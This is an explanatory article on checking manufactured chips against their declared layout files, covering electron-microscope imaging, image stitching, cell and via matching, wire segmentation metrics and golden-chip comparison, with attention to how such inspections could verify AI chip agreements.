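# Checking fabricated chips against their declared design layouts

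## What does it mean to check a chip against its layout?

Checking a chip against its layout means photographing the finished chip at high magnification and comparing the images with the layout, a computer file of geometric shapes from which the factory should have made it. The chip photographed is a die, a single chip cut from a wafer, either before or after packaging. Where the images and the layout differ, someone has to find out whether the factory made something else or whether dust, damage or a poor image caused a false alarm.

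Most public evidence on how well this works comes from research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip during design or manufacture. This research typically considers a company that designs a chip and orders it from an outside factory. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the original layout is free of backdoors and treats outsourced manufacturing and transport as the main danger. Proposals for international agreements on AI have suggested a second use, in which an inspector checks that a chip factory is making the products it has declared and nothing else. The same microscope and software could serve both uses, but the inspector would be testing the factory's own declaration rather than looking for changes to a trusted design.

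### From drawing to silicon

Chip designers usually use software to draw the layout. The software turns a description of the logic into a list of gates and connections, gives each gate a place on the floor plan, and then draws the wires between them. The result is a layout file, commonly in GDSII, a format from 1978 that stores a chip as flat shapes on numbered layers. GDSII files are hierarchical, so a file can store the drawing of a gate once and list every position where that gate occurs. An inspector with the full file therefore knows which gate should be at each position on the die, as well as what shapes to expect there.

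The factory converts the file into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, describes printing as projection, in which light passes through a mask whose pattern is four times larger than intended and optics shrink that pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A complete chip takes 100 or more rounds of printing, with each pattern on top of the last. Between rounds, the factory deposits thin films, etches material away and implants ions that change how the silicon conducts. According to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), the whole process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months, after which a diamond saw cuts the wafer into a few dozen to thousands of dies.

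A die never reproduces its layout file exactly, even when everyone is honest. Light spreads and interferes at these dimensions, so engineers deliberately distort the mask pattern to print the right shape, and the mask may look unlike the pattern it prints. Corners still come out rounded and line widths still vary. The factory also adds features that the designer did not draw, such as filler shapes that make the layer easier to manufacture, alignment marks, and a protective ring around the edge of the die. A useful comparison has to tolerate all these differences and still detect a wrong gate. An agreement between states also raises the practical question of whether the party registers the designer's version of the file or the version that includes the factory's additions.

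Ion implantation poses a different problem because it changes the silicon's electrical behaviour but leaves little trace in an ordinary image. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point to earlier work in which changes to the implantation altered a circuit without causing an obvious anomaly in the image. Special imaging can reveal such differences, but the researchers expect it to be costly and hard to do evenly across an entire die.

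### What a die contains

The transistors, the switches that do the computing, sit at the bottom of the die, in and just above the silicon. Layers of metal wiring above them, joined by short vertical metal connections called vias, connect the transistors into a circuit. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, puts the number of transistors on a modern digital chip at hundreds of thousands to billions. The wiring gets finer toward the bottom, so the structures that matter most for identifying a gate are also the smallest and most deeply buried.

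One way around this is to image the chip from below. Puschner and colleagues milled and etched away the silicon on the underside of their chips to expose the transistor layer, then photographed it from the back, where vias show up as bright spots. *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's overview of its advanced processes, describes A16, a process planned to be ready for production in 2026 that moves power delivery to the back of the chip. Such chips, however, have metal on both sides of the transistors, so removing the silicon is no longer enough to expose them from below.

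Designers assemble most digital logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made layout blocks such as logic gates or one-bit memories. A design may use the same cell many thousands of times. The cells in a library share a fixed height and differ in width, so that software can set them side by side in long rows. Filler cells, which contain no logic, close the gaps that placement usually leaves in these rows, according to *Automatic Place & Route*, teaching material from the University of Texas at Austin.

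Standard cells make the comparison manageable. The layout file lists a cell type at each position, so an inspector only has to check whether the image there looks like that cell, rather than reconstruct the circuit from nothing. There are still many cells to check, since the four chips that Puschner and colleagues examined held between 453,850 and 1,467,851 each. The densest chip fit its cells into less than one square millimetre.

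### Nodes, and why ordinary light is not enough

Chip manufacturing generations are called nodes and have names such as 28 nm or 7 nm, which once referred to a length on the chip but no longer do. For the "2 nm" node, the industry's roadmap lists an expected repeat distance of 45 nm for neighbouring transistor gates and 20 nm for the tightest metal wires. Names and feature sizes can also differ at older nodes. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2024), in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope*, expected the smallest features in a chip from the 130 nm node to measure 160 nm.

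Besides density, the shape of the transistor changes from node to node. The transistors that researchers have studied at nodes down to about 28 nm are planar, meaning the gate lies flat on the silicon. Around 2012, starting at 22 nm, manufacturers moved to FinFETs, in which the current runs through an upright fin with the gate wrapped over it. Gate-all-around transistors, whose gate encloses the channel on every side, followed around 2022. TSMC's 2 nm process went into volume production in 2025. In *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors*, Karapetyan, Zeltmann and colleagues (2026) imaged silicon channels 5 nm thick in prototype gate-all-around devices.

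A light microscope cannot show such things. The finest detail that a lens can separate depends on the wavelength, and Karapetyan and colleagues give the usual formula:

d = 0.61 × λ / α

Here d is the smallest distance at which two points still look separate, λ is the wavelength, and α is half the opening angle of the beam, in radians. For wide angles, the sine of α replaces α. Since a sine cannot exceed 1, green light with a wavelength of 500 nm gives a d of about 305 nm at best in air. About fifteen of the tightest wires on a 2 nm chip would fit side by side in that distance. Electrons at 300 kilovolts have a wavelength of 1.97 picometres, and with an angle of 0.03 radians the formula gives a d of 0.04 nm, less than the width of an atom.

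That last figure is for instruments that send electrons through a very thin slice of material. The standard tool for whole chips is the scanning electron microscope, or SEM, which builds an image by sweeping an electron beam over a surface. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, it resolves a few nanometres, but only at the surface, because the electrons do not travel far into the material. To see each deeper layer, the laboratory has to remove the one above it, which eventually destroys the chip. X-rays pass through the chip, but no existing lens focuses them sharply enough, so the Swiss institute uses ptychography, which computes an image from many overlapping diffraction patterns. In 2024 its researchers reached a resolution of 4 nm on a piece of a commercial chip. The piece was less than 5 micrometres across, far smaller than a whole die.

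### What the picture is compared with

A chip can be checked against a declared layout, which is the design file that the inspected party has registered for the product, or against a golden chip, which is a physical chip that everyone concerned accepts as genuine. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) outlines the golden chip procedure, in which the laboratory polishes or etches away the layers of the suspect chip one at a time, photographs each, and looks for differences from the matching image of the golden chip.

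A chip that matches its layout is only as trustworthy as the layout itself. This is easy to forget when reading the Trojan literature, which assumes the layout is trustworthy. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the design is benign when it leaves the design house, and they exclude disloyal employees, compromised design software and malicious blocks bought from third parties. In this setting, the client knows what the chip should do, wrote or paid for the layout file, and wants to learn whether the factory followed it, so a match is good reason for relief. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk for a general audience, Walendy, e7p and Becker reduce the question to whether the chip a customer orders is the chip that arrives.

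A treaty inspector is in a different position because the inspected party wrote the layout file. That party also made the chips, or chose the factory that did, and it picks which chips go to the laboratory unless the inspector can draw samples independently. A golden chip would also come from that party. If the party wants a forbidden function on the chip, it can draw that function into the layout before registering the layout, and the die will match. The comparison can establish that a chip matches its file, but someone who can read the design has to judge whether the file describes an acceptable product.

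An inspector checking compliance with an agreement may also face a stronger opponent than a client checking a factory's work. Dorschel and colleagues limit their attacker to replacing one standard cell with another from the same library, which a single person with access to the files could do without alarming anyone else at the factory. They impose this limit because they see no practical defence against a factory with unrestricted control over the silicon. A government or company that cheats on an agreement with the full cooperation of its own engineers is much closer to that unrestricted case. Dorschel and colleagues also advise designers to avoid cells that look alike under the microscope but compute different things. An honest client can follow this advice, but it doesn't help an inspector because the inspected party chooses the cells.

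*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2022) points out that a factory can make most of a batch from the declared layout and use a separate mask for the rest, so taking apart a few chips does not show that the others match the layout. This problem arises in both settings.

### Two different lies

An inspector may be looking for either of two deceptions, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

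The first is a substituted product. A factory declares that a production line makes, say, a networking chip, but the line makes AI processors under that chip's name. The second is a local alteration, where the factory makes the declared product but adds or exchanges a few cells. For example, it might put a logic gate where the layout file has a filler cell, or a NOR gate where the file has a NAND gate. Trojan research is almost entirely about the second, because a client would notice a completely different chip as soon as they switched it on.

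A substituted product would differ from the file nearly everywhere, while a local alteration changes only a few cells. In the test by Puschner and colleagues, the attacking team made ten changes on each of four chips, altering 40 of 3,410,580 cells, or about 0.001%. With a substituted product, some positions would match by chance, because filler cells and a few common gates take up a good part of many designs. Even so, the largest of the four chips would probably show hundreds of thousands of mismatches, four to five orders of magnitude more than the ten from local alteration. The gap grows with the size of the chip. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute, advanced circuits have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, could hold some 80 billion transistors,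 enough for 20 billion simple NAND gates at four transistors each.

An error rate that ruins a search for a few altered cells may hardly affect a check of whether the chip is the declared product. Suppose a comparison wrongly flags one in 10,000 unaltered cells. On a chip with 1,467,851 cells, it raises about 147 false alarms, and an inspector looking for ten altered cells has to examine every one. An inspector who only wants to identify the product can accept the 0.01% mismatch rate, because a different design would have produced a rate thousands of times higher.

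How much of the die the laboratory must image also depends on what it is looking for. Nakamura and colleagues note that the location of a compromised feature is often unknown beforehand, so a search for a local alteration has to cover the whole die at a resolution fine enough to tell one cell from another. A substituted product can be detected in almost any patch of logic, possibly at much lower resolution. Memory is less useful for detecting substitution because its repeating pattern can be very similar in two products from the same factory.

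A chip may match its declared layout over much of the die and plainly differ in one region. This can happen when a manufacturer reuses most of a declared design but enlarges one block, such as the one that links processors together. Manufacturers also sell the same die as several products, with some parts disabled after manufacture. These products share one layout, so comparing layouts will hardly tell them apart.

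In an AI agreement, a party seems more likely to cheat by substitution, making a chip from a different design than the one declared, than by adding a few undeclared gates. A party that controls the layout file could include the extra gates in it, so it has little reason to leave them out unless the other side's experts have studied the file closely enough to find them. Published tests mostly measure how well inspectors can find a handful of altered cells, which is harder than detecting substitution, so their scores need to be reinterpreted before they can be used to judge how well substitution can be detected.

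## How is an image of a chip matched to a layout file?

Software can compare a chip with its layout cell by cell or shape by shape. In a cell-by-cell comparison, it checks each position for the declared cell. In a shape-by-shape comparison, it traces the outlines of wires and other structures in the image and compares them with the declared outlines. The cell-by-cell method needs images of only one layer, and it is easier to follow from start to finish because Puschner and colleagues have published the images and code for a complete version.

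### From prepared die to one large image

Sample preparation limits what the image can show. In a good image taken from the back of the die, the vias are bright, the insulating trenches between transistors are grey, and the silicon background is dark.

Uneven removal of material spoils the image. According to Karadağ and colleagues, residue left by milling or etching changes the image's brightness and distorts its geometry, while removing too much material can erase part of the layer. Residue also helps electric charge build up on the surface under the electron beam, which degrades the image further. The operator can also degrade the image by choosing the wrong beam voltage or letting the beam rest too briefly on each point.

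Dust is a simpler problem but hard to avoid. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on a 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues count 161 cells affected by debris or dust, out of 3.4 million across their four chips. The laboratory can't check a hidden cell from the image, so it has to clean the sample or open another die. Karadağ and colleagues also conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. An inspector can use a second die to check the hidden cells only if the factory made both dies with the same masks.

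At the necessary magnification, an SEM image covers only a tiny part of the die. The microscope therefore moves across the die in a grid and takes thousands of overlapping pictures, called tiles. The image of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 tiles. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides the tiles with a 10% overlap between neighbours.

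Stitching software needs the overlap because the stage that carries the sample does not move exactly as instructed. Chalfoun, Majurski and colleagues (2017), in *MIST*, explain that a requested overlap of 10% can come out anywhere between 8% and 12%, so laying the tiles down at a fixed spacing gives a faulty picture. Their program, which Puschner and colleagues name as a suitable tool, works out the real spacing from the images:

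1. It takes the Fourier transform of two neighbouring tiles, which describes each image as a sum of waves. A sideways shift of the image changes the phase of those waves, and from the change the program computes a few candidate shifts.
2. It lays the tiles over each other at each candidate shift and keeps the shift at which the overlapping strips agree best.
3. It estimates from all the shifts together how precisely the stage moves. Where a shift is larger than the stage could plausibly have produced, the program substitutes the median for that row or column. It then searches nearby for the best fit.
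4. It joins the tiles into one image, relying on the overlaps that agree most strongly.

The method assumes that each overlap contains enough distinctive detail, and strong noise can cause errors. Chalfoun and colleagues measured its accuracy on images of stem cell colonies, which look very different from chips. Blocks of memory could be hard to align, because an image of a repeating pattern may fit its neighbour equally well at several shifts.

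An uncorrected stitching error of one micrometre could easily make the software compare the declared cell with its neighbour, because the average cell on the 28 nm chip took up only about 0.66 square micrometres. Chalfoun and colleagues put the repeatability of even a good microscope stage at 1 to 2 micrometres.

### Laying the declared cells over the image

The layout file is easy to read. The script by Puschner and colleagues collects every cell reference in the top level of the GDSII file, along with the cell's bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. It also notes whether the cell's name contains "FILL", which marks a filler cell. The published files contain little more than these rectangles and anonymous labels, where the same label always means the same type of cell.

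Fitting these rectangles to the image is harder, and Puschner called it quite a challenge. An image taken from the back of the chip is a mirror image of the layout, and the die may also have been turned sideways under the microscope. In one published example, the stitched image was flipped horizontally and turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The software corrects for this by swapping the axes or reversing their direction. Filler cells are darker than logic cells in the stitched image, so their pattern across the die can show which orientation is right.

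The researchers then tried to line up the two with a uniform scaling, a shift and a rotation, but found that this did not work. Stitching errors had turned the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid. They used a perspective transformation instead, which sends a point (x, y) in the layout to a point (x′, y′) in the image:

x′ = (a·x + b·y + c) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

y′ = (d·x + e·y + f) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

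The numbers a to f handle shifting, scaling, rotating and slanting. The numbers g and h let the scale change across the image, so edges that are parallel in the layout can converge in the image. Each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs, such as the corners of the cell area, are enough to find all eight numbers.

One transformation for the whole die cannot correct a single misplaced image tile. Dorschel and colleagues, who later worked with the same images, found small offsets remaining from stitching errors and from slight stretching and rotation. The software therefore cuts out each cell with a small margin, and most scoring methods shift the cut-out slightly to find the best fit. However, the margin often includes vias from the neighboring cell.

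Cells of one type can appear on the die as drawn, turned by 180 degrees, mirrored, or both turned and mirrored, so the software puts every cut-out in the same orientation before scoring it.

### Scoring a cell by its appearance

Where the layout file declares a filler cell, the software only has to look for vias, because logic cells contain them and a filler cell should show none. The detector by Puschner and colleagues suppresses noise, keeps pixels above a brightness threshold, and looks for spots of about the right size. It then checks that each spot has enough contrast and correlates it with an artificial brightness gradient, accepting it as a via if the correlation exceeds a set value. If the software finds any via at a filler position, it flags a suspected added cell there. The result depends on the image quality and the settings, and the detector can wrongly accept bright dirt as a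 via.

Where the file declares a logic cell, the software has to decide whether it is the right one. Puschner and colleagues did this with template matching, in which one image of a cell type serves as the template for every other cell with the same label. The usual measure of agreement is the normalised cross-correlation:

r(u, v) = Σ [I(x+u, y+v) − Ī] · [T(x, y) − T̄] / √( Σ [I(x+u, y+v) − Ī]² · Σ [T(x, y) − T̄]² )

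T(x, y) is the brightness of the template at a pixel, and I(x+u, y+v) is the brightness of the cut-out at the same pixel after a shift by u and v. The sums run over all pixels in the area compared, and T̄ and Ī are the average brightnesses over that area. The software tries many shifts and keeps the highest r, which is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for unrelated images, and −1 for a negative of the template.

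Suppose a four-pixel template has brightness values of 10, 10, 50 and 10, with a via at the third pixel. A cut-out with values of 40, 40, 120 and 40 is brighter and has twice the contrast, but its correlation r with the template is exactly 1. Subtracting the averages and dividing by the spread removes both differences. If the cut-out has a second via and its values are 40, 120, 120 and 40, r drops to 0.58.

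In a real cell, one via covers only a small share of the pixels, so an extra or missing via lowers r far less than in this example. Grey trenches and dark background make up most of the image and can affect r more than the vias do. The formula corrects only for changes in brightness and contrast that affect the whole cut-out equally, so a shadow across half a cell or a seam between two tiles lowers r even when the cell is genuine.

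Puschner and colleagues added via-mask matching to tell apart cells that look alike. The via detector turns the cut-out into a mask, an image that shows only the vias. The software then compares this mask with the reference cell's mask, so the trenches and background no longer affect the result. The comparison is only as accurate as the via detector. The user also still has to choose a threshold for each set of images, and the software flags cells that score below it.

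Both methods take the template from the chip under examination and the labels from the layout file. They then test whether all cells with the same label look the same. If a factory replaced every cell of one type with another type, the cells would still match one another and the comparison would miss the swap. To catch it, someone would have to check the templates against the drawings in the full layout file, which seems feasible because a library typically contains only hundreds of cell types. Dorschel and colleagues also describe work by Liu and others that takes the reference patterns directly from the GDSII drawings, which requires detailed access to the cell library.

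This weakness matters little for detecting a substituted product. If the chip were a different product, positions with the same label in the layout file would hold cells that differ from one another.

### Scoring a cell by the positions of its vias

Dorschel and colleagues discard the image after finding the vias and compare only the vias' coordinates, which makes via detection even more important. On the 28 nm chip, a fixed brightness threshold was no longer good enough because the images were noisier and the vias stood out less from their surroundings.

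They replaced the threshold with persistence analysis, which treats the image as a landscape that starts completely under water, with brighter pixels higher. As the water drains, peaks emerge as islands, then neighbouring islands merge. A via appears at a high brightness b and merges with its surroundings only at a much lower brightness d, so its persistence, b − d, is large. Noise merges almost as soon as it appears, so its persistence is small. Because persistence measures each spot relative to its surroundings, it works in both bright and dark parts of an image. However, the method is slow. Extracting the vias took 20 hours on a laptop for the 28 nm chip, compared with 1 to 2.5 hours for each of the others, where thresholding was sufficient.

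Dorschel and colleagues also built a better reference for each cell type. Puschner and colleagues had used the first example the software found, including any dirt or noise in it. Dorschel's team picked 50 examples at random and aligned them in pairs, trying every shift that placed at least one via on top of another and keeping the shift with the most matches. Two vias match if they are less than half a unit apart, where a unit is the minimum spacing between features at that node. The reference includes only vias that appear in a majority of the examples, each placed at the centre of its cluster of detections.

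The majority vote removes random errors effectively. If noise produces a false via at a particular spot in 20% of the images, and the errors are independent, the chance that it appears in more than half of 50 images is about one in two million. The vote cannot help with rare cells, which may occur only a few times on the die, so the researchers recommend checking those references by eye. They checked all of their own references this way, and fewer than 10% needed correction.

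To compare two cells, the software aligns them and calculates the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union:

similarity = matched vias / all vias in the two cells

The published example compares two versions of a two-input OR gate, OR2-D0 and OR2-D1. Of the 16 vias in the two cells, 12 align. Two of the other four are at the bottom of OR2-D1 and have no counterpart in OR2-D0. The last two are at the top left, one in each cell, but are too far apart to match. The similarity is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. A displaced via lowers the similarity more than a missing one because it leaves an unmatched via in both cells.

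Vias from neighbouring cells would distort this score, so the software first aligns the cut-out with the reference and then ignores every via outside the reference cell's outline. If the wrong cell is present but aligns well, ignoring the neighbours' vias makes the wrong cell's mismatched vias have more effect on the score.

Comparing positions works well when the software can find the vias reliably. On the 65 nm chip, the software often mistook bright imaging artefacts for vias, which caused many false alarms. Template matching did better there because the grey trenches stood out and helped identify the cells. Since the two methods fail for different reasons, Dorschel and colleagues suggest using them together.

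### When does a low score count as a mismatch?

Puschner and colleagues flagged a cell when it looked too little like its declared type, whereas Dorschel and colleagues flagged it when another type fit clearly better. This difference matters most when the image is poor.

Suppose the declared cell type has eight vias, and another type of the same width has six vias in the same places and two elsewhere. A clean image of the declared cell scores 1.00 against its own type and 6/10, or 0.60, against the other. If a speck of dirt adds a false via, the scores fall to 8/9, or 0.89, and 6/11, or 0.55. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would flag this genuine cell, but the newer rule would not, because the declared type still fits best. If the factory had swapped the cells, a clean image would score 0.60 against the declared type and 1.00 against the other, and both rules would flag it.

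Dorschel and colleagues justify the rule with a simple probability model. If a cut-out and a reference have n vias between them, of which m match, the probability of seeing that cut-out is proportional to

p_match^m × p_miss^(n − m)

where p_match and p_miss are the probabilities of a match and a miss. The software compares this probability for the declared type and for the alternative. When the inspector suspects one particular swap, such as XOR for XNOR, statistical theory shows that thresholding the ratio of the two probabilities is the best possible test. The researchers simplify the ratio to the difference between the two Jaccard scores, though this seems to hold exactly only when n is the same in both comparisons. When the swap is unknown, the software tests every plausible type in the library and uses the one that fits best.

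Most declared labels are correct, so the software favours the declared type and proposes another only if it fits substantially better. It ranks the cells by how well the declared type fits compared with the best alternative. The inspector starts with the cells where the declared type compares worst and works down the list as time allows. Cells with few vias need more attention because random errors can easily make one type look like another. If two types have identical via patterns, their scores tie, and the inspector must either flag all such cells or pass them all.

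Unlike the older rule, the newer one relies on any replacement coming from the same cell library, as Dorschel and colleagues assume in their attack model. If a factory drew its own cell, that cell might fit every known type badly. No alternative would then fit clearly better than the declared type, so the rule could accept the cell. Also requiring a minimum score would close this gap, but dirt and noise would cause more false alarms.

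### Extracting the shapes first

None of these methods checks the wiring above the cells. A factory could leave every cell in place but connect them differently, and an image of the transistor layer would look the same. To check the wires, the laboratory needs an image of every metal layer. Wires do not come from a library of repeated shapes, so the software has no template to match and has to find them by segmentation, deciding for each pixel whether it belongs to a metal line or the background.

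The result is a black-and-white map of the layer, which the software can convert into shapes and compare with the declared layout. The software can also trace the wires between layers through the vias, recover a list of gates and connections, and compare circuits instead of shapes. Harris, Larson and colleagues point out in *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts* that ordinary design software is built for layouts that contain transistors, whereas a layout reconstructed from microscope images of the metal has none. Their team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States extended commercial tools with three measures of whether two sets of metal layers connect the same points.

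In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image segmentation model from Meta to find metal lines. They trained and tested it on images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structures from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. The model accepts images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but a scanning electron microscope often produces images of 10,000 by 10,000 or more. Shrinking a whole image to fit makes thin lines run together, which creates false connections. Cutting it into small patches preserves the fine lines, but a patch that is nearly all metal or all background gives the model too little context, so it may mistake one for the other or scatter white specks across the segmentation map.

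The researchers therefore run both versions and choose between them patch by patch, using the small-patch version for fine structures and the whole-image version for large or empty areas. Many tiny specks indicate a bad result. If both versions of a patch are speckled, the software sends it to a person.

### Counting electrical errors instead of pixels

A common way to score segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels the software classifies correctly. Researchers also use intersection over union, which divides the area marked as metal in both maps by the area marked as metal in either. Both measures weight all pixels equally, although some pixels matter much more to a circuit than others.

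Suppose two wires run side by side, five pixels apart, in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If the software wrongly fills in a five-by-five square between them, it gets only 25 of about a million pixels wrong, for an accuracy above 99.99%. But the square joins two wires that should be separate, so the reconstructed circuit is wrong. Now suppose an image is full of lines ten pixels wide and ten pixels apart, and the software draws every line one pixel too wide on each side. Accuracy falls to 90%, but every connection is still correct.

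The metric of electrically significant differences, or ESD, which Trindade and others introduced in 2018, counts only errors that change the circuit:

- opens, where the software breaks a continuous line
- shorts, where it joins separate lines
- false positives, where it finds a line that does not exist
- false negatives, where it misses a line

Gehrmann and colleagues divide the number of these errors by the number of metal lines to get an error rate. On new images of the seven chips used in training, their combined method made 263 errors in 36,413 lines, or 0.72%. More than half were shorts.

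Their results show that pixel accuracy can be misleading. The table compares the full method with its two halves and with U-Net, a widely used segmentation network. "Known chips" are those used in training, and "new chips" are seven others.

| Method | Pixel accuracy, known chips | ESD errors per 100 lines, known chips | Pixel accuracy, new chips | ESD errors per 100 lines, new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
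| SAMSEM, combined | 0.972 | 0.72 | 0.959 | 5.53 |
| SAMSEM, whole images only | 0.950 | 5.25 | 0.936 | 10.60 |
| SAMSEM, small patches only | 0.954 | 0.78 | 0.934 | 9.52 |
| U-Net | 0.966 | 4.44 | 0.907 | 44.90 |

On known chips, the two halves of SAMSEM differ by only 0.004 in pixel accuracy, but one makes almost seven times as many electrical errors as the other. U-Net classifies more pixels correctly than the small-patch version but makes more than five times as many electrical errors. Because pixel accuracy doesn't reliably reflect electrical errors, Karadağ and colleagues recommend the ESD metric, though they note that few researchers have adopted it.

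The metric does not detect a change that leaves the connections intact, such as a wire made thinner so that it fails early. It is also sensitive to alignment. In the test on known chips, one image accounted for 92 of the 263 errors because the reference map was slightly misaligned with the photograph, and the metric counted the resulting overlaps as shorts. A declared layout placed carelessly over an image would produce false differences in the same way.

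These error rates measure the software's mistakes on images of unaltered chips. In an inspection, each mistake would look like a difference from the layout. On a chip with a million metal lines, the software would make about 7,200 mistakes at a 0.72% error rate and about 55,000 at 5.53%.

### Why a trained model may fail on the next chip

Across the field, error rates rise on chips that were not in the training data. The last column of the table shows a tenfold rise for U-Net and an almost eightfold rise for SAMSEM, though SAMSEM's error rate starts much lower. Metal lines differ in shape and material between chips and even between layers of the same chip, and magnification, contrast and noise change with the microscope and its settings. Template matching is less affected because it takes its templates from the chip under examination, but its thresholds still need adjusting.

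Part of the drop comes from image quality, which Gehrmann and colleagues say was lower for the seven new chips. In some images, dark halos around the vias covered the metal underneath, and the model had not been trained on anything similar. In others, sample preparation had torn out vias or removed metal lines, leaving only their outlines. A better model might handle the halos, but it cannot reliably recover lines that preparation has removed.

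Training the model to preserve connections, rather than only to classify pixels, cut the number of errors on known chips from 323 to 263, but the number on new chips rose slightly, from 789 to 838. Adding more chips to the training set helped more. The error rate on new chips kept falling as the researchers increased the number of training chips from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off.

These researchers had no design files for any of the 14 chips, so they labeled the training images semi-automatically and checked them by hand. In rare cases, even a person could not tell whether two lines were connected. An inspector with the declared layout could get most of those labels for each new product from the file, provided that someone first confirmed on a sample of images that the file and the chip agree. Retraining would then add little to the total effort, because training on nearly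 the whole collection took about 69 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, while preparing and photographing a chip can take weeks or months.

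## Should the reference be a layout file or a golden chip?

No factory reproduces a layout exactly, so a comparison with the layout file has to allow for ordinary manufacturing effects. A golden chip went through the same manufacturing process as the chip under test, which makes their images much easier to compare. But a match with a golden chip means little unless someone already knows the golden chip is genuine.

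### Comparing one chip with another

The simplest golden chip method subtracts one image from another. *A High Efficiency Hardware Trojan Detection Technique Based on Fast SEM Imaging* (Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues, 2015) describes an early and almost automatic version. The laboratory exposes one layer of the chip, and a scanning electron microscope takes several hundred images of it. Software joins the images and compares the result with the same layer of the golden chip. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* (Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues) reports that Courbon's team evened out the brightness of the two images and then subtracted one from the other. The brightness values cancel where the chips are alike, while an added gate leaves a patch in the shape of its transistors.

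Courbon (2018), in *From an overview of hardware reverse engineering techniques to the practical evaluation*, describes working with two real chips from ETH Zurich, one genuine and one with a Trojan that caused a denial of service when a 32-bit counter held a certain value. Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues (2015), in *SEMBA*, report a 100% success rate and say that the technique detects any Trojan the size of a transistor. That result comes from distinguishing one infected chip from one genuine chip, so it is weak evidence of how many false alarms a larger batch would cause. The method is also meant to catch removed and exchanged gates, but Vashistha and colleagues say that the work covered only additions.

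Subtraction needs precise alignment. If one image is shifted by a single pixel, every edge on the chip leaves a thin line in the result. Stains and uneven etching also show up because they differ between the two samples. *Addressing Class Imbalance and Data Limitations in Advanced Node Semiconductor Defect Inspection* (2024) explains that comparison with a defect-free reference image worked well enough at larger feature sizes, where precise alignment was possible. At the most advanced nodes, machine learning has achieved adequate detection rates.

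Three years after Courbon's papers, Vashistha and colleagues tried comparing a fast, noisy scan with a slow, clean one. This way, a laboratory needs only one slow scan per product and can then scan each suspect chip quickly. They took the chip from a smart card, thinned the silicon on its back to 1 to 2 micrometres, and photographed the transistor layer from that side. Since they had no layout file, they used the clean scan as the golden reference. They had no infected chip either, so they edited the fast images to add, remove and exchange gates.

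A cleaner reference scan reduces the noise in the comparison. Suppose noise falls with the square root of the time the beam spends on each pixel, as random counting noise does. Subtracting two equally fast scans then leaves 41% more noise than a single scan has. If the beam spends ten times as long on each pixel of the reference, the excess falls to about 5%. Most of the remaining noise comes from the fast scan of the suspect chip, and a better reference cannot remove it.

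The software aligned the two images, filtered them, converted them to black and white, and scored their similarity around each pixel. Noise in the fast scans produced false positives, typically spots of a few pixels. The researchers removed many of these by eroding the flagged areas, which removes pixels from their edges until the smallest spots disappear. Judging by the markings on the final images, some false positives and missed changes remained. The golden image's scan speed is 3.2 microseconds per pixel in the paper's text, but 32 or 10 in the captions of the final images.

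This test was easier than Courbon's in one important way, because both scans appear to show the same physical chip, so they differed only in noise and the researchers' own edits. An inspector comparing two separate chips would also face differences in line width, thinning and dirt.

### Why silicon never equals the drawing

With a layout file as the reference, the software must also account for differences between drawn and printed shapes. In *From IC Layout to Die Photo*, Shao, Peng and colleagues (2020) studied these differences on chips from United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese manufacturer with which two of the researchers were affiliated. Besides the rounded corners, they describe lines that print wider than drawn in open areas and narrower between close neighbours. The printed metal can also form a narrow neck where the end of one line points at another line nearby.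 The same drawn rectangle can therefore print differently in two places on one die, so no single correction for the whole chip will fix the mismatch.

Even an ideal print can score badly when its shapes are compared directly with the layout. A via drawn as a square and printed as a circle of the same width covers only 79% of the drawn area. If the software flags every shape that fills less than 90% of its drawn outline, it will flag every via on the chip. A lower limit avoids this but misses real changes of similar size.

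Shao and colleagues call the deliberate changes to the mask optical proximity correction. These changes make it important to register the right data. An inspector who mistook the corrected mask data for a picture of the die would find differences all over a chip that matches its declared design. The shapes the factory was trying to print are a better reference.

Factories add filler shapes, also called dummy shapes, to keep the density of each layer even so that polishing leaves a flat surface. If the registered file lacks them, each one looks like an undeclared addition. Ignoring anything that resembles a dummy shape would prevent these false alarms, but it would also make it easier for a cheating factory to hide an extra wire.

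Vashistha and colleagues note that a factory may also reroute wires and add or remove contacts to raise the share of working chips, and may sometimes move or resize logic cells. They assume that the factory will report these changes to the design house, which is reasonable between a supplier and a paying customer. But a party being inspected under an agreement could claim that a suspicious difference was a late change of this kind. The agreement should therefore probably require the party to register, before production starts, a file that includes the dummy shapes and all such edits but not the optical correction.

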